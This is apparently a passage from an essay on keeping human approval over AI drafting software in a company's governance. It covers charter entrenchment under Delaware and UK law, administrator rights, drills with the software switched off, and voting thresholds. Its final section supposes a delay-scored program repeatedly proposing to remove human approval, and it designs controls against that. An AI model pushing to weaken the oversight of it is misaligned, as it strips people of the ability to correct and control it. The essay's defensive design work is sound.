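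Fioravanti's opinion also explains how to write a stronger lock. In an earlier case, a clause gave preferred shareholders a vote on changes "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise", and the Delaware Supreme Court applied it to a merger. In another, a clause that mentioned charter amendments, followed only by "or otherwise", didn't cover a merger. The example company's charter should therefore expressly apply the lock to removal by amendment, merger, consolidation, conversion or any other means.

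The legislature can also weaken a lock on the approval rule. Until 2022, a Delaware corporation needed the consent of all its shareholders, including holders of non-voting shares, to convert into another kind of entity. The legislature reduced this to a majority of the voting shares by default. It extended existing restrictions on mergers to cover conversions, but that didn't protect a company whose charter restricted only amendments.

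### Entrenchment in British articles

A British company could entrench human approval in its articles, for example by requiring 90 per cent of the votes to remove it. It can't make the provision permanent, because under section 22 of the *Companies Act 2006* a court, or the shareholders acting unanimously, could still change it.

Section 22(2) of the Act would allow shareholders to entrench a provision only at formation or by unanimous agreement, but it is not in force. Better Regulation's *Provisions of the Companies Act 2006 coming into force* reproduces the order that brought the section's other three subsections into force on 1 October 2009 and left this one out. The government was concerned that the restriction could make rights attached to classes of shares hard to create or change. In March 2025, the official text still listed section 22 as only partly in force.

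Presumably, then, an existing British company can entrench its approval rule by special resolution. Holders of 75 per cent of the votes could impose a 90 per cent requirement on everyone who buys shares later, so the choice of threshold matters more than the printed Act suggests.

### Who controls the software

A legal requirement for human approval is of little use if someone can remove it from the software's settings. Administrator rights let a person or program change a system's settings, user accounts and access controls. Suppose a company's purchasing system accepts a new spending limit only with three directors' digital signatures. An IT manager with administrator rights could reduce the number to one and register his own key as a director's. The system would then accept a new limit signed only by him, even though he had no legal authority to make these changes.

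The company should therefore require the same approval to change these settings as to change the fourth rule. It could divide administrator rights between two people outside purchasing, so that neither can act alone. It could also send an auditor a record of every change, kept on a system that the administrators can't edit. The drafting software should have no administrator rights. The supplier's engineers may have administrator rights too, particularly if the software runs on the supplier's computers, so the contract has to restrict what they can do.

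Requiring more signatures also increases the risk that nobody can change the rules. If the system needs seven of the nine directors' keys and three directors lose theirs, the remaining six can't approve a change. An outside law firm could hold sealed recovery keys, and the system could alert every director whenever someone uses one.

Another question is who can replace the software. *Self-governing systems* (2025), which discusses organisations whose rules people and AI systems develop together, asks whether the AI works for the people inside the organisation or for others outside it. It also argues that people's consent to such rules should be informed and revocable. Its examples are mostly shared offices, eco-villages and supply chains, but the point also applies to a company that depends on one supplier. The directors can't easily withdraw their consent if leaving that supplier means losing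 their rules, prompts and approval records. The contract should let them export everything in a format that another program can read, and require the supplier to keep the system running while they move.

### Running the company with the software switched off

The most convincing test of human authority is whether the company can still govern itself without the software. To do so, the directors would need a current copy of the rules, a list of the people who may approve changes, a way to hold and record a vote, and someone who can apply the result.

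The example company could practise once a year with the drafting and monitoring software switched off. The directors would call a meeting, confirm the quorum from an exported copy of the bylaws and vote on a trial change to the spending limit. The head of finance would calculate the preferred shareholders' dividend by hand, and someone in accounts would check that day's orders against the limit.

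These tasks should be manageable. A company that signs 1,000 contracts a year has only about four to check each working day. New drafts would stop, but the existing rules would stay in force. The policy on "material contracts" would probably cause more trouble, because nobody may know how the software has been deciding which contracts are material. If two managers disagree about half of the contracts during the exercise, the company has relied on the software for the rule's meaning as well as its enforcement. It should write clearer guidance before it needs to switch the software off outside an exercise.

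### Binding future owners

The main objection to entrenchment is that today's shareholders may force a bad rule on tomorrow's. In ten years, software might make fewer mistakes than directors, and human approval might add delay without catching errors. The rule could still survive because too few shareholders vote. If removing it takes two thirds of all voting shares and only 70 per cent of shares are voted, about 95 per cent of the votes cast must favour removal. If only 65 per cent are voted, removal fails even if the vote is unanimous.

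A large shareholder can also use a supermajority requirement for her own purposes. At The Trade Desk, the chief executive's 49 per cent of the votes was enough to block any amendment that needed a two-thirds majority. A higher threshold therefore widens consent only if no shareholder can block the change alone.

Suber argues that immutable rules would be undemocratic even if they protected democratic institutions. That is a good argument against forbidding any change to the fourth rule, but not against making its removal slower and requiring more people to agree. If the holders of 75 per cent of the example company's shares usually vote, the company could require approval from 60 per cent of all voting shares, which would be 80 per cent of the votes usually cast. It could also require the board to publish its proposal six months before the shareholders vote. These requirements would still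 let a determined majority of shareholders remove the rule, while preventing three directors from doing so on their own.

The 60 per cent threshold should apply only to amendments that relax human approval. If it applies to every amendment to the clause, shareholders who have relaxed human approval will need 60 per cent again to restore it. The charter should treat human approval as a minimum that the board can strengthen by an ordinary vote. Any amendment that relaxes it should also let the board restore full approval at its next meeting.

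### Whether software may propose changes to the rule

The case for barring software from proposing changes to the approval rule is strong. A program scored on reducing delays would score better without human approval, and a proposer has considerable influence over what a board accepts. The program could also make the same proposal repeatedly. If it did so every month, and each proposal had a 10 per cent chance of being approved because directors were tired or few attended, the chance of at least one approval in a year would be 72 per cent.

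On the other hand, software may notice a fault in the rule that no director has seen, such as approvals repeatedly arriving too late for safety repairs. A ban on software proposing changes is also hard to enforce, because the head of purchasing could ask a chatbot for a draft and submit it under her own name.

The company can separate reporting a problem from proposing a solution. The software could report to the board that six safety repairs waited more than a week for approval, but it wouldn't be allowed to draft an amendment or put one on the agenda. A director would have to propose the amendment, and an outside lawyer would write the text. If the head of purchasing brought a draft from a chatbot, a director would still have to sponsor it and explain to the other directors why the company needed it.

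The bar should apply to tightening the rule as well as loosening it, since a stricter approval requirement, such as a higher quorum, can let one absent director block everything. It should also cover the definitions of "change" and "authorised human", because editing either could weaken the rule without changing its main sentence. The company would lose little, since it should rarely need to amend the rule and a lawyer can draft a single clause in an afternoon.
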